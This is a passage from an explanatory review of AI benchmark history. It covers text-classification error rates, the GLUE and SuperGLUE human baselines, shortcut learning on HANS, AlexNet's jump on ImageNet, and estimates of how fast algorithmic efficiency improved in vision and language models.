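Random guessing gets 50% wrong with two classes and 80% wrong with five, so chance alone would make the five-class error only 1.6 times as high. Most of the increase probably comes from neighbouring ratings, since one customer may give three stars and another four in almost the same words, and no system could reliably tell such reviews apart. On Yelp, the best five-class error was 9 times the best two-class error in 2015, and this ratio rose to 20 because the two-class error fell by a larger proportion.

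Merging classes raises scores. 20 Newsgroups contains 18,846 posts from 20 online discussion groups. Some papers report scores of about 96.5% after merging the groups into four broad classes, while BERT gets about 87% on all 20. A gap this large between two papers may therefore reflect only a difference in the class set, even though both use the same name for the dataset.

Some text datasets have hundreds or thousands of labels and allow several for each document. Researchers often score them with F1, which combines precision and recall, the two measures behind PASCAL VOC's average precision:

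F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a document has four correct labels and a system gives it three, two of them right, the system's precision on that document is 67%, its recall 50% and its F1 57%. The scores below are averages over all test documents. The word counts have the same kind of weighting as before and feed into a small network with one wide hidden layer.

| Dataset | Labels | F1, weighted word counts | F1, BERT | F1, best pretrained network |
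|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, online comments | 28 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Reuters news | 90 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| DBpedia with narrower topics | 298 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Amazon product types | 531 | 80.3 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| EconBiz, economics papers | 5,661 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 45.6 |

The number of labels is again a poor predictor of difficulty. All the systems did far better with 298 encyclopedia topics than with 28 emotions, because each topic has its own vocabulary, while recognizing an emotion often depends on tone.

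On EconBiz, which has by far the most labels, a small network trained from scratch on weighted word counts beat BERT. Many of the labels are rare, and a network trained from scratch may adapt more easily to this uneven distribution. But pretraining doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since T5, another pretrained network, scored 45.6, practically the same as the small network. A larger version of BERT scored only 33.6, which suggests that BERT was hard to train on this dataset. The weighting was essential, since the small network scored only 23.2 with unweighted counts.

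### Strong old methods and badly tuned new ones

Scores from the first paper to use a method can exaggerate progress. The next table compares a decades-old method, support vector machines using weighted word counts, with two pretrained networks on five smaller datasets. DeBERTa is a successor to BERT. Ohsumed contains medical abstracts sorted by disease, R8 and R52 are sets of Reuters news stories, and Movie Reviews contains single sentences.

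| Dataset | Classes | Support vector machine | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 83.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| R8 | 8 | 97.5% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| R52 | 52 | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Ohsumed | 23 | 69.3% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| Movie Reviews | 2 | 77.4% | 86.9% | 90.0% |

BERT made only about 25% fewer errors than the old method on 20 Newsgroups and 14% fewer on Ohsumed. The gain was much larger on Movie Reviews, where BERT made 42% fewer errors and DeBERTa more than 50% fewer. Pretrained networks take word order into account, and sentiment depends on word order more than topics do. R52 is an exception among the topic datasets, with 46% fewer errors.

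The support vector machine outperformed many methods published between it and BERT. On Ohsumed, an LSTM that started from pretrained word representations had an accuracy of 51.1%, 18 points below the support vector machine. TextGCN, a well-known method that learns from a network of links between words and documents, did worse than the support vector machine on all five datasets.

TextGCN's original scores were higher because its developers used the test documents, without their labels, during training. Such a system can't classify a new document without retraining, and its scores don't belong in the same series as those of systems that process the test documents only after training.

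Weak versions of older methods also distort comparisons. Published accuracies for standard-size BERT on Ohsumed range from 60.5% to 73.5%. Part of the difference comes from settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lowering it by less than a third raised BERT's accuracy from 71.5% to 73.5%. For DistilBERT, a smaller version, lowering it by a tenth added 2.6 points.

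The lowest of these scores comes from a paper on GLTC, another method that links words in a network. The paper reports 71.8% for GLTC, 11 points above its own BERT result, but a well-tuned BERT beats GLTC by almost two points on Ohsumed and by more than six on Movie Reviews. Ritzert found the same problem in graph learning. Published BERT scores on R8 vary by only about 1.4 points, so the problem is worse on some datasets than on others.

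None of this undermines the long series for IMDb or DBpedia, where each score came from serious effort by the method's developers or later users. Reported leads over BERT are less reliable. Dozens of methods that link words in graphs appeared between 2022 and 2024, and on most of these datasets they do no better than a well-tuned pretrained neural network.

General-purpose language models have raised scores less than one might expect, at least when labelled examples are plentiful. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, reached 92.4% on Movie Reviews with 16 examples per class in its prompt, compared with 90.0% for DeBERTa. But that result depended on a smaller fine-tuned network to choose the examples from the full training set. With examples picked at random and a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 89.2%, and on R8 it scored 91.6%, well below the support vector machine. Much stronger models now exist,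 but their training data may include the old test sets, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

### Halving times for text and images

The table compares the pace of progress on text benchmarks with the pace on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet over roughly the same years. All the final scores come from systems that learned from outside data.

| Benchmark | Classes | Starting error | Error in late 2019 | Halving time |
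|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.5% (2015) | 0.63% | 1.6 years |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 2 | 4.36% (2015) | 1.37% | 2.4 years |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 2 | 14.6% (2013) | 2.9% | 2.6 years |
| Amazon, positive or negative | 2 | 4.93% (2015) | 2.11% | 3.3 years |
| IMDb | 2 | 5.9% (2016) | 3.20% | 3.4 years |
| DBpedia | 14 | 1.31% (2015) | 0.60% | 3.6 years |
| AG News | 4 | 7.64% (2015) | 4.45% | 5.1 years |
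| ImageNet, top-1 | 1,000 | 19.4% (2015) | 12.5% | 6.3 years |
| Yelp, stars | 5 | 37.95% (2015) | 27.05% | 8 years |
| Amazon, stars | 5 | 40.43% (2015) | 31.67% | 11 years |

Overall, text classification progressed about as fast as image classification. The pace varied more within each field than between the two, and it was more closely related to how ambiguous the labels were than to the number of classes. Progress was slowest on star ratings, which have only five classes but overlap heavily. Top-1 error on ImageNet, where labels are also ambiguous, fell slowly too.

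Zhang and colleagues' datasets were new in 2015, so the first improvements came easily. The error on DBpedia fell by 36% in the first year but by only 29% over the next three, so the halving time rose from 1.6 years to about six. Extrapolating from the first year's pace would have given an error of about 0.2% by the end of 2019, a third of XLNet's.

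## GLUE and SuperGLUE, 2018 to 2019

Once developers could fine-tune a single pretrained network for many text tasks, they had reason to test it on many tasks at once. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Developers upload their system's answers to a website, which scores each task and averages the nine scores.

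### Nine tasks and one average

Eight of the nine tasks are classification tasks. The ninth, STS-B, asks for a rating of how similar two sentences are. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured the human scores in the table. Where a task has two scores, the table gives their mean.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Best first system, April 2018 | BERT, October 2018 | People |
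|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 33.6 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence from a film review positive? | 67,000 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 73.7 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 92.7 |
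| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 74.3 | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 79.8 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | 2,500 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | Whom or what does a pronoun refer to? | 634 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| Average | | | 70.0 | 80.5 | 87.1 |

One RTE text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The system must decide whether this implies that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but the text doesn't imply it, so the right answer is no.

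WNLI uses puzzles that people find easy. For example, a text might say that Mark told Pete many lies about himself, that Pete put them in his book, and that "he" should have been more truthful. Grammar alone doesn't show whether "he" is Mark or Pete, but a reader knows it is Mark because Mark told the lies.

The GLUE score averages results from nine tasks that use several kinds of score, so it isn't an accuracy. On CoLA, for instance, which uses a correlation, uninformed guessing gets 0, while always giving the more common answer on WNLI gets 65.1. The tasks also count equally, although QQP has 391,000 test examples and WNLI has 146. A single WNLI answer therefore moves the GLUE score by almost 0.08 points.

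Neither BERT nor any of the first systems beat 65.1 on WNLI. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 82.1 for the model without this task, as well as the official 80.5.

### From 70.0 to 88.5 in fifteen months

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Averaged word representations | 58.9 |
| April 2018 | LSTM trained on all nine tasks, with pretrained word representations | 70.0 |
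| By October 2018 | OpenAI's GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 |
| May 24, 2019 | BigBird, a later version of MT-DNN | 83.9 |
| June 6, 2019 | MT-DNN, improved again | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 |

BERT brought the largest gain. GPT was also pretrained, but unlike BERT it interpreted each word using only the words before it. Devlin and colleagues built a smaller BERT with the same size and nearly the same design as GPT. Excluding the WNLI task, it averaged 79.6 and GPT averaged 75.1, although the two were also pretrained on different prediction tasks. The full BERT, with three times as many weights, averaged 82.1 and improved on the smaller BERT most in tasks with few training examples.

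*Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, by Liu, He and colleagues, describes MT-DNN, a model that started from BERT and learned the GLUE tasks together. Its accuracy on RTE was 81.4%, compared with BERT's 70.1%, probably because learning from the 393,000 examples in MNLI, a similar task, made up for RTE having only 2,500.

On June 6, 2019, Microsoft announced that the improved MT-DNN had passed the human estimate. Much of the late progress came from WNLI, the smallest task. In May, BigBird trailed people by 3.2 points overall, but on the other eight tasks it averaged 86.2 to their 85.9. Part of that lead came from a new version of QNLI, on which BERT also scored higher. Researchers then found a way to generate more training examples for WNLI, and the best accuracy there rose from 65.1% to 90.4%. Those 37 additional correct answers added 2.8 points to the GLUE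 average, and the record average rose by 4.5 points between May 24 and early July.

XLNet's 88.4 was above the human average, but *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) found that the model beat people on only four of the nine tasks. Systems were also far behind people on a separate set of sentence pairs, which GLUE's developers wrote to test logic and grammar and which doesn't count towards the score. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't hold. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 100, six language researchers averaged 80, while the best of the first systems scored 28 and the best in mid-2019 scored 42.

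### How people got 87.1

For each task, Nangia and Bowman gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples, and excluded anyone who got less than 65% right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test examples, or 145 for WNLI, and the majority label was used as the answer.

Nangia and Bowman call the result a conservative estimate, since people with more training would probably do better. On CoLA, the crowd workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. On QQP, people did worse than BERT, partly because the researchers couldn't find concise instructions that matched the dataset's labels. BERT could learn what the labellers meant from 364,000 examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on only 1,000 examples, its QQP score fell below the human score, and with 500 examples per task its GLUE average was 68.5.

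On the examples where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points compared with 6.6 on the full set. This comparison favours people, because dropping the examples they disagreed on removes many of their mistakes.

The baseline is probably higher than a single worker would score, because it uses the majority vote of five workers, much as a committee of networks combines several predictions. It is also imprecise. With 500 examples per task, the standard error of the human average is roughly half a point, so MT-DNN's lead of 0.5 points in June 2019 was effectively a tie. XLNet's lead of 1.3 points was probably real, but the crowd workers it beat had been trained only briefly.

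### SuperGLUE to the end of 2019

SuperGLUE, the harder successor, appeared in May 2019, a month before a model passed GLUE's human baseline. Its developers asked other researchers for task ideas and received about 30. They dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or that people needed long training to do, so the benchmark was designed to start with a large gap between model and human scores. The final eight tasks include RTE and a new version of the pronoun puzzles.

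In COPA, one of the new tasks, a model chooses between two possible causes or effects of an event. For example, it has to decide whether my body cast a shadow over the grass because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass. In WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. Several tasks have very little training data, and COPA has only 400 examples.

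| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Most frequent answer | 47.1 |
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training on related labelled data | 71.5 |
| By October 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 |
| – | People | 89.8 |

Wang and colleagues had expected the gap to be hard to close, but models closed 95% of it in five months. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues trained their version of BERT for longer and on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which had 11 billion weights, about 32 times as many as BERT.

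*DeBERTa* reports that an ensemble of Microsoft's models of that name scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE as of January 6, 2021, above the human baseline. That lead depends on which scores are averaged. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divides each of DeBERTa's scores by the human score and finds a mean ratio of 1.01 over the eight tasks, but 0.99 when the benchmark's two diagnostic sets are included.

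### Why GLUE fell faster than ImageNet

Models reached GLUE's human baseline about 14 months after the benchmark's launch. On ImageNet, they took five years from the first contest to get below Karpathy's 5.1% error rate.

The main reason is that general pretrained models arrived at about the same time as GLUE. BERT came out six months after the launch and closed 61% of the gap between the best system at launch and human performance. Every task could start from the same pretrained network, so improving that network raised scores across the benchmark. Fine-tuning also took little compute. Devlin and colleagues write that anyone starting from the pretrained BERT could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips. By contrast, the winners of the early ImageNet contests had to train their networks from scratch, and the method that transformed the contest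 arrived only in its third year.

GLUE also started closer to its human baseline. If the distance from a perfect score is treated as an error rate, GLUE systems had to reduce it from 30 to 12.9 to match the human baseline, or 1.2 halvings. ImageNet systems had to reduce their error rate from 28.2% to 5.1%, or 2.5 halvings. By this rough measure, progress on GLUE was about twice as fast as on ImageNet, rather than four times as fast.

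Even that comparison makes the language models' progress look faster than it was, because GLUE's tasks were older than GLUE. Researchers had worked on parts of RTE since the mid-2000s and on the film-review sentences since 2013. The 14 months count only from GLUE's release, and machines had needed much longer to reach human scores on some of its tasks.

### Doubts about "superhuman" scores

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) argues that high scores on SuperGLUE and similar benchmarks don't justify claims of superhuman language understanding. One objection is that people and machines answered different questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, machines answered all 3,245 test questions and people answered 100. A random sample of 100 doesn't favour either side, but it makes the comparison imprecise. The human accuracy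 of 89% has a standard error of about three points, so even the largest lead among the top five systems the paper lists, 3.4 points, could be due to chance.

For most tasks, the human score is based on the majority answer of five workers, but the 80% on WiC is an average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and low pay may have made some workers less careful.

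Wrong labels are a more serious problem, since a system can learn the labellers' habits from the training data and people can't. In MultiRC, a reading test, one question is about what affects how a moving object's motion changes. The answer key marks "mass of the object" as right and "the object's mass" as wrong. Machines also had their largest lead on MultiRC. T5 beat people there by nearly nine points in 2019, and without this task it would have trailed them by 2.3 points overall instead of 0.9.

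Declerck and colleagues conclude there was no real evidence that language models of the time were superhuman. They add that, without fairer tests, nobody could claim people were still better either.

### Where BERT's word-overlap rule fails

A system can also score well by using a rule that happens to work on the test set. In MNLI, the first sentence usually implies the second if it contains all of the second sentence's words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it.

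To find out whether BERT relied on the rule, they generated HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs. The set covers three versions of the rule, and guessing would get 50% right on each.

| When the rule assumes an implication | Example where it fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
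| The first sentence contains all the words of the second | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The words also appear in an unbroken sequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The words also form a complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The smaller version of BERT got 84% of the ordinary MNLI test right. On HANS pairs that merely swapped who did what to whom, it got none right. People found the HANS sentences somewhat hard too. Crowd workers got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the rule gave the right answer, so they probably weren't using it.

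BERT's errors on HANS seem to have come more from its training data than from its design. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, and its MNLI score hardly changed. But BERT had partly just learned the sentence patterns in those pairs. When the researchers left some patterns out, BERT did well on some of the omitted patterns but got 0% on sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers".

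BERT still has the same weakness when trained in the ordinary way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports about 10% accuracy on HANS's word-overlap pairs where the rule fails. A method that finds such shortcuts and discourages the network from using them raised this to 54%, though results varied widely between training runs. It also lowered the MNLI score by about one point.

Newer general-purpose models still lose accuracy on ANLI, another set of trick questions. People wrote sentence pairs for it that fooled the strong models of the time, and other people checked the answers. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), GPT-4o scored 81.5% on MNLI and 71.4% on ANLI, where guessing gets about a third right. Mistral Large 3 fell from 80.7% to 63.6%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 74.2% to 57.7%. These drops of 10 to 17 points are much smaller than BERT's on HANS, but the two sets test different things.

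The same paper reports a test in which all nouns were removed from the MNLI sentences. GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage over guessing, even though the sentences no longer stated who or what they were about. Some of that remaining advantage may be legitimate, because the other words can still reveal a contradiction. The rest could come from shortcuts or from having seen the test examples during pretraining.

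## Measuring the pace of progress from ImageNet results

ImageNet results show how far error rates fell, but forecasters want a rate of progress that they can project forward or compare with other fields. Some have looked at how far AlexNet's result was ahead of the earlier trend. Others have estimated how quickly better methods reduced the computation needed to reach a given score.

### How far AlexNet jumped ahead

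The winning top-5 error on ImageNet was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* expresses the 2012 jump as years of progress at the earlier rate. It extends the 2010–2011 trend to 2012 and divides the amount by which AlexNet beat that trend by the yearly improvement before AlexNet.

The raw error rate was falling by 2.4 points a year, and extending that trend gives 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7.0 points lower, which equals 2.9 years of improvement at that pace (7.0 / 2.4). The same calculation works on other scales.

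| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | Line extended to 2012 | AlexNet | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 16.4% | 2.9 years |
| log₂(1 / error) | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.61 | 4.1 years |
| 1 / error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 4.21 | 6.10 | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years, so on every scale AlexNet fell short of the ten-year jump that the group was testing for. Converted back into error rates, the three lines' values for 2012 are nearly the same, at 23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%. The results differ because the gap between about 23.6% and AlexNet's 16.4% is a different size on each scale.

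AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible scales than the raw error rate, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. A straight line through the raw error rates would also reach zero by 2022. But AI Impacts can't choose between the other two scales, since a curve of any shape can pass through two points.

The yearly improvement, which every result is calculated by dividing by, is also a single difference between two contests. The organisers replaced 321 classes between the two. If the new classes were one point easier than the old ones, real progress was 1.4 points and the jump on the raw scale becomes 5.7 years. If they were one point harder, the jump becomes 1.8 years.

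One more year of slow progress before AlexNet would have changed the conclusion. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, so without AlexNet the record would have stayed at 25.8%. Measured against that flatter trend from 2010 to 2012, AlexNet's lead equals about 8 years of progress on the raw scale, 10 on the logarithmic scale and 13 on the reciprocal scale.

AlexNet cut the winning ImageNet error rate by 36% from 2011 to 2012. The winning rate then fell by about a third per year on average until 2017, so AlexNet's reduction was equal to just over a year of progress at the later pace. AlexNet thus marked the start of a faster trend, though a forecaster in 2012 could not have distinguished this from a one-time jump.

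### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Logarithmic plots made by srconstantin in 2017 show clearly straight lines for some of the six image datasets and for the ImageNet record. A straight line means errors shrink by the same proportion every year.

srconstantin compared these lines with the ratings of chess and Go programs, which also rose steadily, and concluded that returns to additional processors and training data had been roughly constant. On this view, doing more of the same would keep producing steady gains in narrow tasks, at least for a while.

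However, a straight line over time doesn't show how much computing power the gains required. Thompson and colleagues list the hardware used to train three ImageNet networks. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five to six days in 2012, and ResNeXt-101 trained on eight for more than ten days in 2017. In 2019, Noisy Student trained on about a thousand of Google's specialised chips for six days. If developers had stopped increasing their computing budgets, the gains would probably have slowed. A forecaster who extends the line therefore also assumes that these budgets will keep growing at the same rate.

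### The computation needed to match AlexNet

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation by measuring how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score. Algorithmic progress, in this sense, is the reduction in computation that comes from better methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this idea to ImageNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

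Hernandez and Brown trained a series of well-known networks, mostly with public code, and measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet. The target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which their own copy of AlexNet had reached. They calculated the computation for each network by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set before the network reached the target.

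| Network | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG, 11 layers | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| Residual network, 50 layers | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's score. It took 4 passes over the training images instead of 90, and half as many operations per image. That is about five and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one every 16 months by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Over the same period, Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains would have cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's score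 by a factor of nearly 500.

Accuracy and efficiency don't always improve together. VGG was far more accurate than AlexNet at the end of training, but it used more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

The 44-fold gain depends on training details. AlexNet already had 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, with a doubling about every 17 months. The schedule for the learning rate, or size of the training steps, mattered more. The standard programs cut the rate sharply after 30 passes, and many networks matched AlexNet on the 31st. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often made a network two to four times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy without noticeably changing its own final accuracy. AlexNet kept its original schedule, so part of the measured gain may come from better tuning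 of the newer networks.

Other choices probably made the gain look too small. Designers built the newer networks for high final accuracy, so most were larger than necessary to match AlexNet's score. Shrinking the 50-layer residual network made it 2.1 times as efficient. The series also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over hand-designed features, which might have needed an enormous amount of computation to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown therefore think the 44-fold figure could be a large underestimate of algorithmic progress in image classification over the period.

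The method counts only the compute used in the final training run, so the total leaves out the computer search that helped design EfficientNet.

AlexNet's score was also far below the state of the art by 2019, so matching it with less computation need not help anyone set a new record. Hernandez and Brown checked one higher target, the accuracy of the 50-layer residual network. EfficientNet reached it with a tenth of the computation about four years later, which corresponds to a doubling every 17 months. This supports the estimate based on AlexNet, although the check used only two networks. Progress outside image classification was sometimes much faster. In translation, the computation needed to match a 2014 system's score fell by a factor of 61 in three years.

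### Separating computation, data and methods

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted one equation to the published results of many networks instead of retraining a few. They built on Thompson and colleagues' collection of ImageNet results and worked with 124 networks. The equation relates top-1 accuracy *P* to the computation and images used in training:

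*P* = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *C* describes the effective computation and *D* the effective data, so a shortage of either one limits accuracy. The fitted values are

*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 *t* + 0.154 ln *c*

*D* = 1.783 + 0.019 *t* + 0.063 ln *d*,

where *t* is the number of years since 2012, *c* is the training computation as a multiple of AlexNet's, and *d* is the number of training images as a multiple of ImageNet's 1.28 million. The fit also allows for random variation around the predicted accuracy.

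For AlexNet, *t*, ln *c* and ln *d* are all zero, so the equation gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%, close to the actual 59.3%. With the same computation and images but 2019 methods, it gives 76.8%.

A year of better methods adds 0.159 to *C*, as much as multiplying the computation by 2.8. The computation needed for a given *C* therefore halves every ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled versions of the data and got an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

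The two ends of that interval imply very different amounts of progress. Over seven years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 10 if it halved every 25 months, several hundred if it halved every nine months, and about two million if it halved every four months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well inside the interval.

Several problems make the estimate imprecise:

- The halving time is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The yearly gain could be anywhere from 0.028 to 0.212, and the ratio changes greatly when the number in the denominator is close to zero.
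- Newer networks usually also had more computation, so the data contain few direct comparisons between old and new methods with equal budgets.
- Most papers didn't report their total computation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's design and the length of training, or from the hardware and training time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed.
- Quite different sets of values fit the data almost equally well. In 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets, depending on the version of the equation, the fit jumped to a distant solution.

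The equation also assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Most of the results came from later years, and there were too few to estimate each year separately, so the study can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

To estimate how much the year, the computation and the data each contributed to an improvement, Erdil and Besiroglu changed them one at a time and recorded how much each change raised the predicted accuracy. Each factor's contribution depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged it over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values.

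| From | To | Better methods | More computation | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Residual network, 50 layers | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Residual network, 50 layers | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Most of the early gains came from better methods, while most of the later ones came from more computation and data. The BiT-L experiment fits this pattern, since more data and longer training alone added 6.2 points of accuracy. By the fitted equation, computation and data together account for about 7 of the 10 points between the 50-layer residual network and BiT-L.

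Erdil and Besiroglu say their rate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's partly because Hernandez and Brown's target, AlexNet's score, is easy to reach. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the computation required halves every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.7 months for 88%. The equation also limits accuracy to σ(1.783), or 85.6%, with ImageNet's own images and the methods of 2012, however much computation a developer uses. For a target near or above such a limit, a small improvement in methods appears to save a vast amount of computation.

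Their other reason is that Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet with modern software libraries, which may have hidden some progress. This probably explains less, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

Thompson and colleagues offer a third estimate from similar data. They added a time trend to their analysis of ImageNet networks and found that three years of better methods improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in computation. This implies that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 11 months. The three estimates of the halving time all fall between roughly 9 and 16 months, but they are based on many of the same networks, so they are not independent.

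### A forecast of what lower errors would cost

Thompson and colleagues used the same kind of data to estimate how much computation further progress on ImageNet would require. They argue that, in theory, the computation for a network with more weights than training examples should grow at least with the fourth power of performance, so halving the error would take at least 16 times as much. In their ImageNet data, the power was about 9 (95% interval 7 to 13.9) when they counted the operations for one pass through the network, which means that halving the error takes about 500 times as much computation. When they used the capacity of the training hardware and the training time instead, the power was about 14, which means about 16,000 times as much.

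They then projected two targets from the best top-1 error of 2020. A second version, in which computation grows exponentially with performance, fit the data about as well.

| Top-1 error | Computation, power law (billion operations) | Cost, power law | Cost, exponential version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (2020) | 10¹⁴ | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | 10¹⁹ | $100 billion | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | 10²⁸ | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |

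The two versions differ by a factor of 100 million at 5% error, although the same data support both. Thompson and colleagues presented the figures to show how much more efficient hardware and methods would have to become. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums.

In their later article in *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted by Mind Matters (2021), extrapolating the gains of recent years suggested that error would fall to 5% by 2025, and that reaching this level would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The record reached 9.0% in 2022 with CoCa, which Thompson and colleagues name as the best image classifier in a revised version of their paper. The strongest vision networks of 2025 still had errors of around 10%, about twice the projected level.

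This fits the warning that progress would become too expensive, but it is weak evidence for the projected costs. If the computation needed grows as the 14th power of 1/error, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 9.0% should take about 30 times the computation used in 2020. If it grows exponentially, the figure is about 600 times. Both estimates assume that methods stay the same. At Thompson and colleagues' own rate of algorithmic progress, two years of better methods would reduce the 30-fold increase to about 7-fold. We can't tell from the score alone which of these multiples was right.

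Wrong labels are another reason the error stopped falling. An estimated 9% to 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, so a network can reach 5% error on the original labels only by reproducing many of those mistakes. The power law does not include this floor and predicts that error will keep falling toward zero. If 8 points of the 11.5% error in 2020 had been unavoidable, CoCa would have removed about 70% of the remaining 3.5 points, which looks like rapid progress. Extrapolating a benchmark's error therefore requires an estimate of the floor as well as the slope.

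### The same method for language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the fitted-equation approach to text. It measured how well models predict the next word in Wikipedia articles and in a standard collection of news text, instead of their classification accuracy. The data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

Their equation relates the prediction error *L* to the number of adjustable weights *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

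*L* = *A* / *N*′^*a* + *B* / *D*′^*b*.

Here *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. *N*′ and *D*′ are the effective numbers of weights and words, which grow by a constant percentage each year even when the real numbers stay the same. That growth represents algorithmic progress. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the yearly growth rate of effective computation is the sum of the two growth rates.

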